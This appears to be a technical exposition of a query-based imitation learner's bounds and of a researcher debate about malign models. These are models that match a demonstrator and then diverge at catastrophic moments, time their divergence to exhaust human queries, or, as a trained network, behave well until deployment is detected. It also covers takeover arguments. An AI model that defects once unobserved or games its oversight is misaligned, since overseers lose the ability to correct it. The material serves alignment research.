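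One of their examples shows that the gap is real. Suppose there are 1,000 models with equal weight. The true one predicts 1 at every step forever. Each of the other 999 predicts 1 up to its own step, a different one for each model, and 0 from then on. Each of the first 999 steps therefore eliminates exactly one wrong model. At each of these steps, a predictor that compares the best model for each possible next symbol finds one surviving model that predicts 0 and another that predicts 1, so it gives each symbol probability 1/2. Its squared errors add up to 499.5. The mixture gives 0 a probability of only 1/1,000 at the first step, and its squared errors over the whole sequence add up to about 1.3.

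The mixture can be badly wrong only when most of the weight is on models that are wrong at that moment, and each such mistake removes most of that weight. This can happen only about ln(1/w) times, where w is the demonstrator's prior weight. The highest-weighted model, by contrast, may hold only a thousandth of the total weight, so its failure removes only that thousandth, and the next leading model can then fail too.

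An imitator that takes the minimum does worse in this comparison, because one dissenting model in the top set is enough to cause a query. With α at 1/1,000 or below, it would query at all 999 steps of the example. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a version of this case with catastrophic predictions in place of the zeros, in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen agreed that the number of queries in that case is of order 1/w, and said that the bound he had proved is even worse.

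How much this matters depends on the models. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, found that the total error can still be of order 1/w even when every model is a coin. Suppose the true coin is fair and its rivals land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. With a million rivals of equal weight, the total squared error of the best single model is at least 11,900, compared with at most 13.8 for the mixture. But this total builds up extremely slowly. After n tosses the expected error is of order (ln n)/n or less, and most of the loss comes too late for anyone to see. Under mild conditions on the prior, even the total falls to near the mixture's level.

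In the example of the 1,000 deterministic models, all the losses come in the first 999 steps. So models that differ slightly from the truth at every step do limited harm, while those that match it exactly and then diverge, each at a different step, do more.

### Why the dependence becomes quartic

Theorem 1 on its own contains only one factor of 1/w. The other three come in through α, which has to be well below w for Theorem 2 to be of use. If we write α = δw, where δ is the accepted risk of ever losing the true model, and w is small, then

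s ≈ 24 × |A| / (δ³ × w⁴).

Halving w multiplies s by 16. If the prior halves for each extra bit of program length, adding one bit to the demonstrator's shortest program has this effect, and adding ten multiplies s by about 10¹². The limit on the number of queries contains only the cube root of s, so it rises by a factor of about 2.5 per bit. The time before the limit becomes informative still rises by the full factor of 16. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1%, which makes the imitator more cautious, multiplies s by 1,000.

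Cohen and colleagues call the quartic dependence a weakness of their approach. They suggest that a better rate might be possible with additional assumptions, or even without them.

### The travel agency against the bound

The simulated travel agency shows how far the bound can be from what happens. Its demonstrator has 17 possible actions (doing nothing, or one of 16 combinations of answers), and α is 10⁻¹⁴. The posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues print for step 1,000 show that the 531,441 models began with equal weights. For the second client's Michelin star, the demonstrator had by then answered yes 44 times out of 44. The base-2 logarithm of the weight for "yes one time in three" stands at −69.74, relative to 0 for "always yes". This is exactly 44 times the logarithm of 1/3, which leaves no room for any difference in the starting weights. So w is 1/531,441, and

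s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

The bound for a run of 32,768 steps is then about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries, while the imitator made 487 on average. An imitator making a decision every nanosecond would have to run for about 7 × 10³³ years before the bound fell below the number of steps.

The choice of α explains only part of this gap. The researchers set α far lower than they needed to: α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the theorem allows at most a five-in-a-billion chance of ever losing the true model. But even with α = w/100, s would still be 3.3 × 10³¹. The main reason for the gap is that the bound has to hold for every possible list of models, including lists whose models disagree one at a time. The travel agency's models disagree all the time, so the number of queries there grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, while the bound grows in proportion to 1/α.

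Theorem 1 therefore shows that queries eventually become rare in every environment and for every demonstrator on the list, but it cannot be used to predict how many hours of a person's time an imitator will need. Cohen and colleagues could still present it as part of the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments, because earlier results described only what happens in the limit.

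### Raising w by pre-training

The theorem applies to whatever weights the imitator starts with, so programmers can let the demonstrator act for the first N steps and then use the posterior weights as the new prior. Cohen and colleagues propose this as an informal remedy. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict one action and half on models that confidently predict another, a single demonstration nearly doubles the true model's weight. Ten such demonstrations would raise it about a thousandfold and, with α raised to match, cut s by a factor of about 10¹². This adds few queries, because an untrained imitator queries at nearly every decision anyway.

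In the published travel agency run, the demonstrator's answers had raised the true model's weight to at least 0.2 by step 1,000. The table gives s for the agency's 17 actions under different starting points.

| Starting point | w | α | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the researchers ran it | 1/531,441 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Same prior, 1% risk | 1/531,441 | w/100 | 3.3 × 10³¹ |
| Weights at step 1,000, 1% risk | 0.2 | 0.002 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
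| True model almost certain, 1% risk | near 1 | 0.01 | 6.1 × 10⁸ |

Pre-training removes twenty orders of magnitude, but the last row is a floor. Even an imitator that is already nearly sure of the right model has to run for more than 600 million steps before the bound becomes informative. The constants and the 1/α³ alone account for that.

The remedy also requires the programmers to estimate the new w, as they did the old one. An unlucky run of demonstrations can lower the true weight, but by the argument behind Theorem 2, the chance that it ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most 1/10.

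The more serious limit is that demonstrations do not change the relative weights of models that predict them equally well. In the example with 1,000 deterministic models, 500 demonstrations only double the true model's weight, from 1/1,000 to 1/500. If all the wrong models matched the demonstrator through step N, the first N demonstrations would not change the weights at all.

The argument in Cohen and colleagues' later *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that a very broad list always contains models of this kind. For any model on the list, there is also a copy that makes the same predictions until a certain event first occurs and different ones afterwards. The copy needs a slightly longer program, and if it takes 30 more bits, its prior weight is about a billionth of the original's. Until the event occurs, every demonstration multiplies both weights by the same number, so the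 copy still has about a billionth of the original's weight after a trillion demonstrations.

More data uses up the simple events, gradually leaving more complicated ones that take more bits to describe, but this happens extremely slowly. According to the same paper, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Its practical comparison is with self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets and keep encountering unprecedented road conditions.

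Pre-training can therefore raise w only to a ceiling set by the total weight of such copies. If they hold a thousand times as much weight as the true model, w stays below 1/1,000 until the events in question begin to happen. In the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that the early phase would go quickly. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he wrote, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. Christiano accepted that the practical bound would be logarithmic "for a while", but replied that if the scheme's safety depends mostly on this phase, the phase needs its own theorem, since Theorem 1 does not cover it. Cohen agreed, but suspected that the theorem might end up assuming what he had argued informally.

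### Bounds since 2022

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed the imitator as a base for reward-seeking learners. They still cited the 2022 result unchanged and described the finite sum of cubes as encouraging. Other work on the number of queries mostly assumes that the environment restarts. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the queries a learner makes over T rounds of H steps each. Part of its proof finds the first query in each round and then counts up to H queries for that round, which matters little when rounds are short. But if the environment never restarts, there is only one round and H is the imitator's whole lifetime, so this way of counting doesn't carry over. Foster and colleagues prove lower bounds for learners that choose when to query, but they count an episode as a single query however often the learner asks during it, which doesn't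 carry over to a single endless episode either.

For a related problem, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bounds how often a reward-seeking agent hands control to a mentor out of caution. This bound grows with ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model of the world, not of the demonstrator. The agent decides by averaging over all its models, so one low-weight model that disagrees with the rest usually cannot trigger a handover.

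## Whether fewer questions are possible when some models are malign

The bound on queries is so large mainly because of models that match the demonstrator for a long time and then diverge, each at a different step. Acting once on a model that diverges at an arbitrary moment may do little harm, but a malign model predicts the demonstrator well until a wrong action would be disastrous, and then predicts that action. In the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, several alignment researchers debated how many queries an imitator needs to be safe from malign models, and whether a different rule could work with fewer.

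### Where malign models come from and how a query stops them

A list of all programs is bound to contain malign models, and the worry is that some are short enough to have more prior weight than the true model. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that they might be, and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). (The Solomonoff prior is the one that halves for each extra bit of program length.)

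A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might suspect that someone in another universe uses short programs to make predictions. If they output a copy of some person's behaviour, the program that simulates them becomes a well-supported model of that person, and they can then insert a false prediction when it serves their ends. The program doesn't have to describe the person or the deception, because the beings work those out themselves, so it could be shorter than an accurate description of the person.

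People in the debate therefore speak of malign models as having aims and strategies, though these belong to the simulated beings. The imitator's defence works the same way whatever the reason for the divergence. Suppose the demonstrator operates a chemical plant, and the top set contains the true model and a malign one that has matched it for a million steps. At the next step, the true model gives probability 1 to the operator keeping a valve closed, and the malign model gives probability 1 to the operator opening it. The lowest probability that any model in the top set gives each action is 0, so the imitator queries the operator. The operator keeps the valve closed, and Bayes' rule reduces the malign model's weight to 0, whatever its record.

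If the malign model had given "closed" a probability of 0.1 and "open" 0.9, the imitator would have queried with probability 0.9 and otherwise closed the valve itself, so it would not have opened the valve in either case. Cohen wrote in the comments that queries become infrequent but "they will still be well-timed".

All this requires the true model to be in the top set, which is likely by Theorem 2 if α is small enough. Koen Holtman, one of the commenters, described what could happen if the true model is not in the top set. In his example, every top-set model predicts an action that kills the demonstrator, and the imitator takes it. When the models later disagree, the imitator queries and nobody responds. If the system records this as the demonstrator doing nothing, the updates eliminate every model that expected anything else. The imitator then agrees perfectly with a demonstrator who does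 nothing, so comparing their later actions would not reveal that the imitator had killed the demonstrator.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a malign model might do harm through the physical side effects of running it on a computer rather than through its predictions, and that queries would not prevent this. The best remedy she knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

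### Christiano's hard case

Christiano asked what happens when nearly every model is malign. Suppose there are N deterministic models with equal weight, so the true model's prior weight w is 1/N. The imitator makes N decisions. At one of them, and nobody knows which, all N − 1 malign models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one malign model predicts a wrong action and the rest agree with the true model.

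With N = 1,000, 999 models agree at the first decision and one disagrees. The model that disagrees is usually malign, but at one decision it is the true model. All the models have the same weight and the same record of correct predictions, so the imitator cannot tell these situations apart and has to query every time. If it followed the majority instead, it would be right 999 times and cause the catastrophe once. The Bayesian mixture's small total error therefore does not rule out a catastrophe, since a single mistake can cause one.

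Cohen noted that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because each query removes the model that disagreed. The split shrinks to 998 against one, then 997 against one, and so on. When the catastrophic decision comes, one answer removes all the remaining malign models. If that decision is equally likely to come at any point, the imitator needs about N/2 queries on average, which Cohen conceded is still proportional to 1/w.

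Christiano thought that w for a real person is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which corresponds to a shortest program of more than 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. 1/w would then have more than 30 trillion digits. A number of queries logarithmic in 1/w would be far smaller, about 10¹⁴ if each answer halved the weight of the rival models.

Cohen expected each early answer to remove a large share of the models, and he was not convinced that this logarithmic phase ever ends. If it does, he argued, the surviving models can all predict the demonstrator, so the malign ones must also contain the information needed to do so. The length of the person's description then largely cancels out of the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's, and the number of queries grows at most in proportion to that ratio.

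He also expected many malign models to diverge at once, because some moments offer much better opportunities for harm than others. Simulated beings with different aims might choose the same moment and predict different harmful actions, but one query would remove all of their models. If half of the remaining malign models diverge each time, removing 1,000 of them takes about ten queries instead of 1,000.

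### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy showed how to do most of the learning with a logarithmic number of queries, assuming that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that every model is deterministic. Kosoy also assumed that the programmers know that the malign models' total prior weight is at most ε and the true model's prior weight is at least δ. (These are Kosoy's symbols; earlier sections used ε for an error rate and δ for the accepted risk of losing the true model.) The programmers begin by discarding every model with a prior weight below δ.

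At each step, the learner computes p₀, the total prior weight of the surviving models that predict 0, and p₁, the same total for 1. It never rescales these weights. If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts 1, it takes action 0. If p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts 0, it takes action 1. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator and discards every model that predicted the wrong action.

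Cohen explained why this keeps malign models from determining the learner's action. They can contribute at most ε to either total, so if one total exceeds the other by more than ε, it would still be larger without them. The learner therefore acts only when it would have done the same with no malign models on its list.

While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner queries only when the surviving models are split nearly evenly by weight. Each answer then removes about half of the weight, so this can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. Once the surviving weight falls to about ε, malign models could hold nearly all of it, so the learner queries at every disagreement. Each answer removes at least one model, and each model has weight at least δ, so there can be about ε/δ of these queries.

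For example, let ε = 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) and δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion). About 30 queries bring the surviving weight down to around 2⁻³⁰. If each further query removes a model of weight 2⁻⁴⁰, the remaining weight runs out after at most 2¹⁰ (1,024) more queries. The total is about 1,054, whereas 1/δ is about 1.1 trillion. A strict count adds about ten queries for the transition between the two phases.

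In the previous section's example, there are 1,000 deterministic models, and the wrong ones switch from 1 to 0 one after another. The top-set imitator would query 999 times, while Kosoy's rule, with ε and δ both set to 1/1,000, makes ten queries. It acts without asking while the models that have switched are clearly outweighed, and it first queries at step 500, when they make up half of the total. The answer removes all 500 of them, and the process repeats with the rest.

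In Christiano's hard case, the rule saves nothing. The malign models have nearly all the weight there, so ε/δ is about N.

Kosoy's rule asks fewer questions but gives up exact imitation. When the learner follows the side with more weight, the true model may be on the other side, and the learner then does something the demonstrator would not have done. Kosoy assumes that such mistakes are safe as long as no malign model caused them. In the travel agency example, one such mistake could lose the agency the client who insists on a Michelin star. She had noted of an earlier version of this assumption that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless model. Her rule also needs an estimate of ε, as well as the estimate of w that Cohen and colleagues need.

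Christiano agreed that the rule settles how many queries a Bayesian learner needs when the demonstrator is deterministic. For demonstrators who randomise, he conjectured that the learner needs on the order of (ε/δ)² queries, because a malign model could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one blatant error. He gave no derivation, but small shifts do take many observations to detect. For example, it takes on the order of 10,000 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

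| ε | δ | Queries that halve the weight | Removals one by one (ε/δ) | Conjectured order for random demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻³² | 30 | 4 | 16 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 30 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ | 30 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over to random demonstrators. With deterministic models, the learner's query probability is always 0 or 1, so it can tend to zero only by eventually staying at 0. With random models, it could fall like 1/t, which tends to zero but has an infinite sum.

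### Could ε/δ be 2¹⁰⁰?

The last row of the table shows the case that worried Christiano. He gave "significant probability" to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At a billion queries per second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 40 trillion years. He argued that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, an honest model could easily need 100 bits more than a malign one, since 100 bits is only a ten-billionth of the total.

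Cohen's best guess was that honest models are shorter than malign ones. He reasoned that a malign model has to compute what the person would do and also decide when and how to deviate, so it contains an honest model. Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need queries to deal with malign models, since programmers could use the shortest model that fits. Cohen agreed, and was working on the problem in case his guess was wrong.

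Cohen also pointed out that a large weight does not by itself lead to many queries. A single malign model with a thousand times the true model's weight still takes only one query to remove. But Christiano replied, and Cohen accepted, that one short malign program implies many others, because adding useless bits to it gives a new program. If the shortest malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, around 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs are at most as long as the honest one.

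Kosoy at first thought that a large ε/δ would be the least of our problems, because if a malign simulation explained our observations much better than ordinary physics, we would probably be living in one. She withdrew the argument after Christiano objected. A model of the world has to specify both the laws of physics and which of the many data streams in that world it is predicting (the "bridge rules"). Beings who wanted to influence important decisions would copy only the data streams that matter to those decisions, so a malign program could leave out much of the bridge rules even if its account of physics were no better.

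To fix this, she proposed a new prior that would choose the physics by program length and then the bridge rules by drawing a simple machine with random wiring. Every model would get a large allowance for bridge rules, so a malign model would gain little from its shortcut. Christiano thought that a prior written in advance would leave some other gap to exploit. He preferred to build a predictor that would itself find any improvement a simulated being could find. Kosoy replied that most flaws in a prior would lower the weight of honest and malign models alike.

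In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he no longer dismisses the malign prior argument. The program-length prior has no built-in assumption that its data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain rather than, say, the inside of a star. An honest model needs extra bits to specify this, and a malign one may not. Wyeth does not know whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify the beings' universe. He also says that universe would need a simple description, life that evolves fairly quickly, and inhabitants who have a great deal of computing power and care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

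In a 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that the malign program has no length advantage over an honest one. If concentrating on important and exploitable data streams saves bits, an honest program can sample from such streams directly, which they consider simpler than describing beings who sometimes decide to do so. The beings also have to find the right stream among all the important ones, and this takes them as many bits as it takes the honest program.

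They add that if the malign explanation were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. Wyeth's account offers an answer. People know that whatever makes predictions about their universe is part of it, but the prior doesn't include this knowledge, so it may give the malign explanation more weight than a person should. The main argument instead depends on whether "important data stream" takes fewer bits to define directly or through the beings' choices. Both sides compare descriptions in words rather than actual programs, so a gap of 100 bits either way is hard to rule out.

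### Would malign models diverge at different times?

The number of queries also depends on whether malign models diverge together, as Cohen expected, or one at a time. Diverging one at a time would help them as a group by wearing down the people who answer the queries. But Cohen argued that each model would do best to diverge at the most valuable moment, even if others do too.

Christiano replied that a moment is valuable to a malign model only if the imitator might fail to ask the demonstrator. If the imitator is 99.99% likely to ask at the best moment and much less likely to ask at a slightly worse one, the model should choose the slightly worse one. He compared the models to firms, which avoid selling in a crowded country if they can still make a profit elsewhere.

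He then quantified the argument by supposing that the operators will tolerate only a billion queries and that there are two billion malign models. There must be some among the two billion best opportunities for harm at which the imitator queries with a probability of at most one half. A competent malign model could diverge there, so the expected loss is at least half the harm of the two-billionth-best opportunity.

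Cohen answered that the imitator queries whenever a top-set model disagrees, rather than distributing a fixed number of queries in advance, so a small enough α leaves no unguarded opportunities. The simulated beings could then only make small shifts among actions the demonstrator might take anyway, or wait. Waiting would help them only if enough other models diverged first and the operators, tired of answering, raised α. Cohen doubted that any of the beings would choose to have its model diverge first, since only those still waiting would benefit.

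The two arguments differ mainly in what they assume about the operators. If the operators never change α and answer every query, the malign models fail whether or not they spread out. If the operators have a limit, enough malign models can exhaust it. Cohen said he would judge the imitator by the long-run share of steps with a query rather than the total number of queries, so many queries spread over a very long time could still count as success.

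Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, asked why the malign models could not coordinate by all matching the demonstrator until the true model had left the top set, and then diverging together. Cohen replied that the models never interact and have only one chance each, so a model that diverged early would benefit from the others' waiting without waiting itself. He added that waiting would be pointless if α were small enough, because the true model would never leave the top set. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that some simulated beings might cooperate because they would prefer any malign model's success to none. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, since a world shaped by some other malign model would probably be worth little to them.

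### Does the Bayesian setting assume the problem away?

Hubinger had raised a more basic objection earlier in the discussion. He wrote that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away" by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. Inner alignment, a term Hubinger coined, concerns the risk that training produces a model with goals of its own. In practice, developers train a neural network and cannot be sure what kind of model results.

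Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the work mostly leaves aside what makes the problem hard in practice, but disagreed that it assumes the problem away. Bayesian updating selects among models, just as training does, and the model it selects might be malign. With some probability, the imitator's rule prevents a malign model from doing harm. Kosoy called Hubinger's objection "completely unfair". She wrote that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a separate problem.

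Hubinger then added a note that he no longer endorsed his comment. He had thought the Bayesian learner represented the trained model, when it represented the training process. After reading the paper more closely he was "a lot more excited about this research", but he still thought that most of the danger lies in the ways ordinary training differs from Bayesian updating. Training a network resembles finding one highly probable model, with no obvious way to find the rest of the top set. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, but this takes more computation and the networks may make the same mistakes.

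She also proposed training a single network to know when to ask. It would make predictions in a huge number of artificial worlds drawn from the prior, and would receive a reward for accurate predictions, a penalty for bad ones and neither for asking. Hubinger objected that a network might learn to behave well in training and wait for a sign that training was over, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for the trainers. Kosoy replied that if the real world is itself a draw from the same prior, nothing distinguishes it from the training worlds. Hubinger thought that any system capable enough to be useful could tell the difference. The two agreed that this depends on realizability, and Hubinger doubted that it holds in practice.

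### The wider case for imitators

Cohen and Hutter argue that even an imitator that never queries the demonstrator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to distinguish from any human, so training it to be indistinguishable from one should lead it away from such behaviour.

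This argument is strongest for an imitator's typical behaviour. In Christiano's hard case, a learner that follows the majority gets 999 out of 1,000 decisions right and still causes a catastrophe, so an imitator can be very accurate on average without being safe. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on the paper's answers to six arguments about how an imitator might go wrong, including Christiano's argument about simulated beings.

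Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made two of the other arguments. The first is that good prediction requires a goal-directed part that decides what to pay attention to, and that this part might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so the simplest model of their effects covers only the computation and gives the part no reason to act on the world. If this is right, it also makes the side-effect attacks that worried Kosoy less likely, at least from goal-directed parts of this kind. Yudkowsky's second argument is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter answer that the planner's output is only used to make a prediction, and nothing carries out the plan.

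David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that "achieve X optimally" may be simpler to describe than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn to do the former. But even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result, and a capable learner would notice the difference. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that continues a story in which a superintelligent AI takes over. Cohen and Hutter point out that the imitator would be imitating a human author, who would not know how to take over the real world.

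The sixth argument adapts one by Hubinger and colleagues to imitation. It supposes that training produces a network with a goal-directed part, which imitates people only to keep training from changing it and pursues its own goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter object that this part would need to believe that its world continues after each training step, but that nothing in its task requires this belief.

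They also doubt that the goal-directed part could protect itself from being trained away. During training, its only useful function is to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the goal-directed part with one. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because in some network designs the same parameters may serve both parts, and they put more trust in arguments that do not depend on network design.

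## How closely the whole history matches the demonstrator's

People who replace a demonstrator with an imitator want events to go much as they would have with the demonstrator. The probability of an event depends on every action leading up to it, so Cohen and colleagues compare two distributions over whole histories, one with the imitator in charge and one with the demonstrator choosing every action.

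### Why a shrinking error per step is not enough

Robotics engineers encounter this problem in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a robot with low imitation error on recorded data can still fail when it acts on its own, and recommends also testing it on complete tasks.

Theorem 3 of Cohen and colleagues concerns single steps. Let E be the event that the true model is in the top set at every step, which has probability at least 1 − α/w by Theorem 2. The total gap at a step is the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the demonstrator's probability of taking the action and the imitator's probability of taking it without asking. If E holds, none of the imitator's probabilities exceeds the demonstrator's, so the total gap equals the query probability θ. By Theorem 1, the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is at most the constant s.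 Given E, the expected sum of the cubed total gaps is therefore at most s/(1 − α/w).

A finite sum of cubed gaps gives little protection by itself against actions the demonstrator never takes. Suppose another learner presses a button that the demonstrator never presses, with probability 1/t at each step t from step 2 onward. Its gap from the demonstrator tends to zero, and the cubes of the gaps add up to only about 1.6. But the chance that it has not pressed the button by step 1,000 is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 999/1,000, which is one in a thousand. The imitator avoids this because, while E holds, it never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, so it never presses a button that the demonstrator never presses.

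### Which way round to measure the divergence

The smallest interesting case has two models and two actions. At each step, a sales representative decides whether to offer a discount. The frugal model, which is the true one, assigns probability 0.01 to offering a discount, and the lavish model assigns 0.99. Each model has a prior weight of 1/2.

Suppose a learner never watches the representative. Before the first step, it draws one of the two models at random according to the prior weights, then follows that model forever. It produces each history with the probability that the Bayesian mixture assigns to that history, so by dominance KL(demonstrator ‖ learner) is at most ln(1/w), or 0.69 here, however long the learner runs.

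By this measure the learner is an excellent imitator, even though half the time it offers far too many discounts. The probability of ten discounts in a row is 0.45 for the learner and 10⁻²⁰ for the real representative. The divergence in the other direction, KL(learner ‖ demonstrator), is about 22 after ten steps and grows by about 2.25 with every further step.

Cohen and colleagues bound KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) because a small KL(demonstrator ‖ learner) would hardly limit the learner from doing things the demonstrator wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* interprets KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) as the average evidence an observer would get, from the record of the learner's behaviour, that the learner was acting and not the demonstrator.

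The same paper shows why capping only the more familiar total variation distance would not be enough. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A reward-seeking learner can use the whole allowance on whatever earns the most reward. The paper proves that only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even if the policy the learner has to stay near is a perfect copy of the trusted person. An outcome with probability zero under the demonstrator can then become as likely as the cap permits. Its probability stays at zero if the KL divergence, with the learner's distribution as the first argument, is finite.

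### At most 1 + θ times as likely

At a given step, let d be the demonstrator's probability for some action and m the lowest probability that any top-set model gives it. The imitator's run can reach this action in two ways. The imitator takes it without asking, with probability m, or it queries, with probability θ, and the demonstrator then takes it with probability d. The total is m + θd. While the true model is in the top set, m is at most d, so

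probability of the action with the imitator in charge ≤ (1 + θ) × d.

Theorems 4 and 5 both rest on this inequality. In the two-model case, the lowest probability that either model assigns is 0.01 for a discount and 0.01 for no discount, so θ, the probability of asking the demonstrator, is 0.98 at the first step. The total probability of a discount is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198, which is 1.98 times the demonstrator's. It nearly doubles because the imitator offers a discount itself as often as she would, and she may also offer one when asked.

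If d is zero, the total is zero. If θ is zero, the imitator matches the demonstrator exactly. It also matches her exactly if θ is 1, since she then makes every choice, but the inequality still allows a factor of 2. The inequality is therefore loosest early in a run, when an untrained imitator queries at almost every decision.

### Fairness

The environment's factors cancel in the ratio of a history's probabilities under two policies, provided that they are the same whoever is acting. Applying the one-step inequality at every step then shows that, as long as E holds, a history is at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)(1 + θ₃)… times as likely with the imitator in charge as with the demonstrator.

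The cancellation requires a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An environment is fair if the probability of each observation does not depend on the query markers, which record who chose each action. A demonstrator is fair if her choices do not depend on the earlier markers. Theorems 4 and 5 require fairness, unlike Theorems 1 to 3.

Suppose a client stops replying after finding out that software wrote some of the emails. The client leaves even if the imitator sends the same emails the representative would have sent. This would never happen if the representative wrote every email, so an event of probability zero becomes likely without any imitation error.

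Fairness can also fail because the demonstrator changes. A representative who now answers one email a week may get worse at it. The imitator can learn her out-of-practice behaviour, but the theorems compare the imitator with a representative who answered every email and stayed in practice.

Strict fairness is hard to achieve because people use an imitator to free some of the demonstrator's time. If she spends that time phoning the same clients, what they write in their emails depends on how often the imitator queried her.

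### Theorem 4: the divergence over a whole run

By the one-step inequality, each step adds at most ln(1 + θ) to the divergence, and this is never more than θ. The KL divergence over a whole history is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. It is therefore at most the expected sum of the query probabilities, which is the expected number of queries. The limit on queries in t steps, t^(2/3) × s^(1/3), becomes a limit on the divergence as well. Call this limit Q. Theorem 4 states that, given E,

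KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) over t steps ≤ Q/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

The corrections come from conditioning on E and are small when α is much smaller than w. At α = w/100, they add about 2% and 0.01.

As t grows, the upper bound on the divergence per step falls to zero, but the upper bound on the total divergence grows without limit. The total itself could also grow without limit, because a sum can be infinite even when the sum of the cubes of its terms is finite, but Theorem 4 does not prove that it does.

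Total divergence matters more than average divergence, as the chat experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* illustrates. The learner, playing a teacher, used most of its KL allowance in switching to silence, and staying silent then added almost no divergence. When the researchers made the chats longer with the same total allowance, the divergence per word fell, but silence was about as frequent as before under the smaller of two allowances and more frequent under the larger. They advise developers to think about total divergence. Their learner sought reward and the imitator does not, but in either case a low average is compatible with an early and lasting change in behavior.

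Theorem 4 as printed conditions both the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions on E, which can make the divergence infinite. In the two-model case with α = 0.1, suppose the representative chooses every action and starts with a discount. The frugal model's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.01, so the model leaves the top set and E fails. Given E, the representative therefore never starts with a discount. The imitator still can, because a discount it chooses itself changes no weights and leaves E intact, so the divergence is infinite. Conditioning only the imitator's distribution fixes this, and the same bound then follows from the one-step inequality.

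With this repair, the limit on the divergence over ten steps of the two-model case is 358. The actual divergence is zero, because given E the imitator offers a discount with probability 0.01 at every step, as the representative does.

### Theorem 5: rare events stay rare

Most guarantees for imitation limit the expected loss and assume that no outcome is worse than some fixed amount. Cohen and colleagues object to this because people keep the worst outcomes the rarest. If an event's probability rises from 1% to 2%, the expected loss grows about as much as if it had risen from one in a billion to 1%. The second change is far more alarming, since the demonstrator may have had a very good reason to keep the event so rare. Theorem 5 therefore limits the probability of each event separately and needs no cap on how bad the event is.

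Let B be a bad event within the first t steps, p its probability if the demonstrator chooses every action, and x the probability that B happens and E holds when the imitator is in charge. If the query probabilities added up to at most K in every possible history, the product of the factors (1 + θ) would be at most e^K, so x would be at most p × e^K.

Theorem 1 gives no such limit for every history, only for the average. If B is rare, the histories in which it happens may be the very ones in which the imitator queried far longer than usual. When an event has probability x, the sum of cubes within it can be up to 1/x times the overall average, which is s/x. The expected sum of the query probabilities within the event is then at most Q/x^(1/3), and the argument gives

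x ≤ p × exp(Q / x^(1/3)).

Cohen and colleagues solve this for x with the Lambert W function (the inverse of y × e^y) and then replace the function with a slightly weaker expression in logarithms. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows the shape of the result more directly. Whenever x is larger than p, it satisfies

x ≤ (Q / ln(x/p))³.

As p shrinks, the limit on x falls roughly as the cube of 1/ln(1/p), which is what "polylogarithmic" means here. The limit becomes a thousand times smaller when ln(1/p) becomes ten times larger, that is, when the probability falls from p to about p¹⁰.

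### The smallest case in numbers

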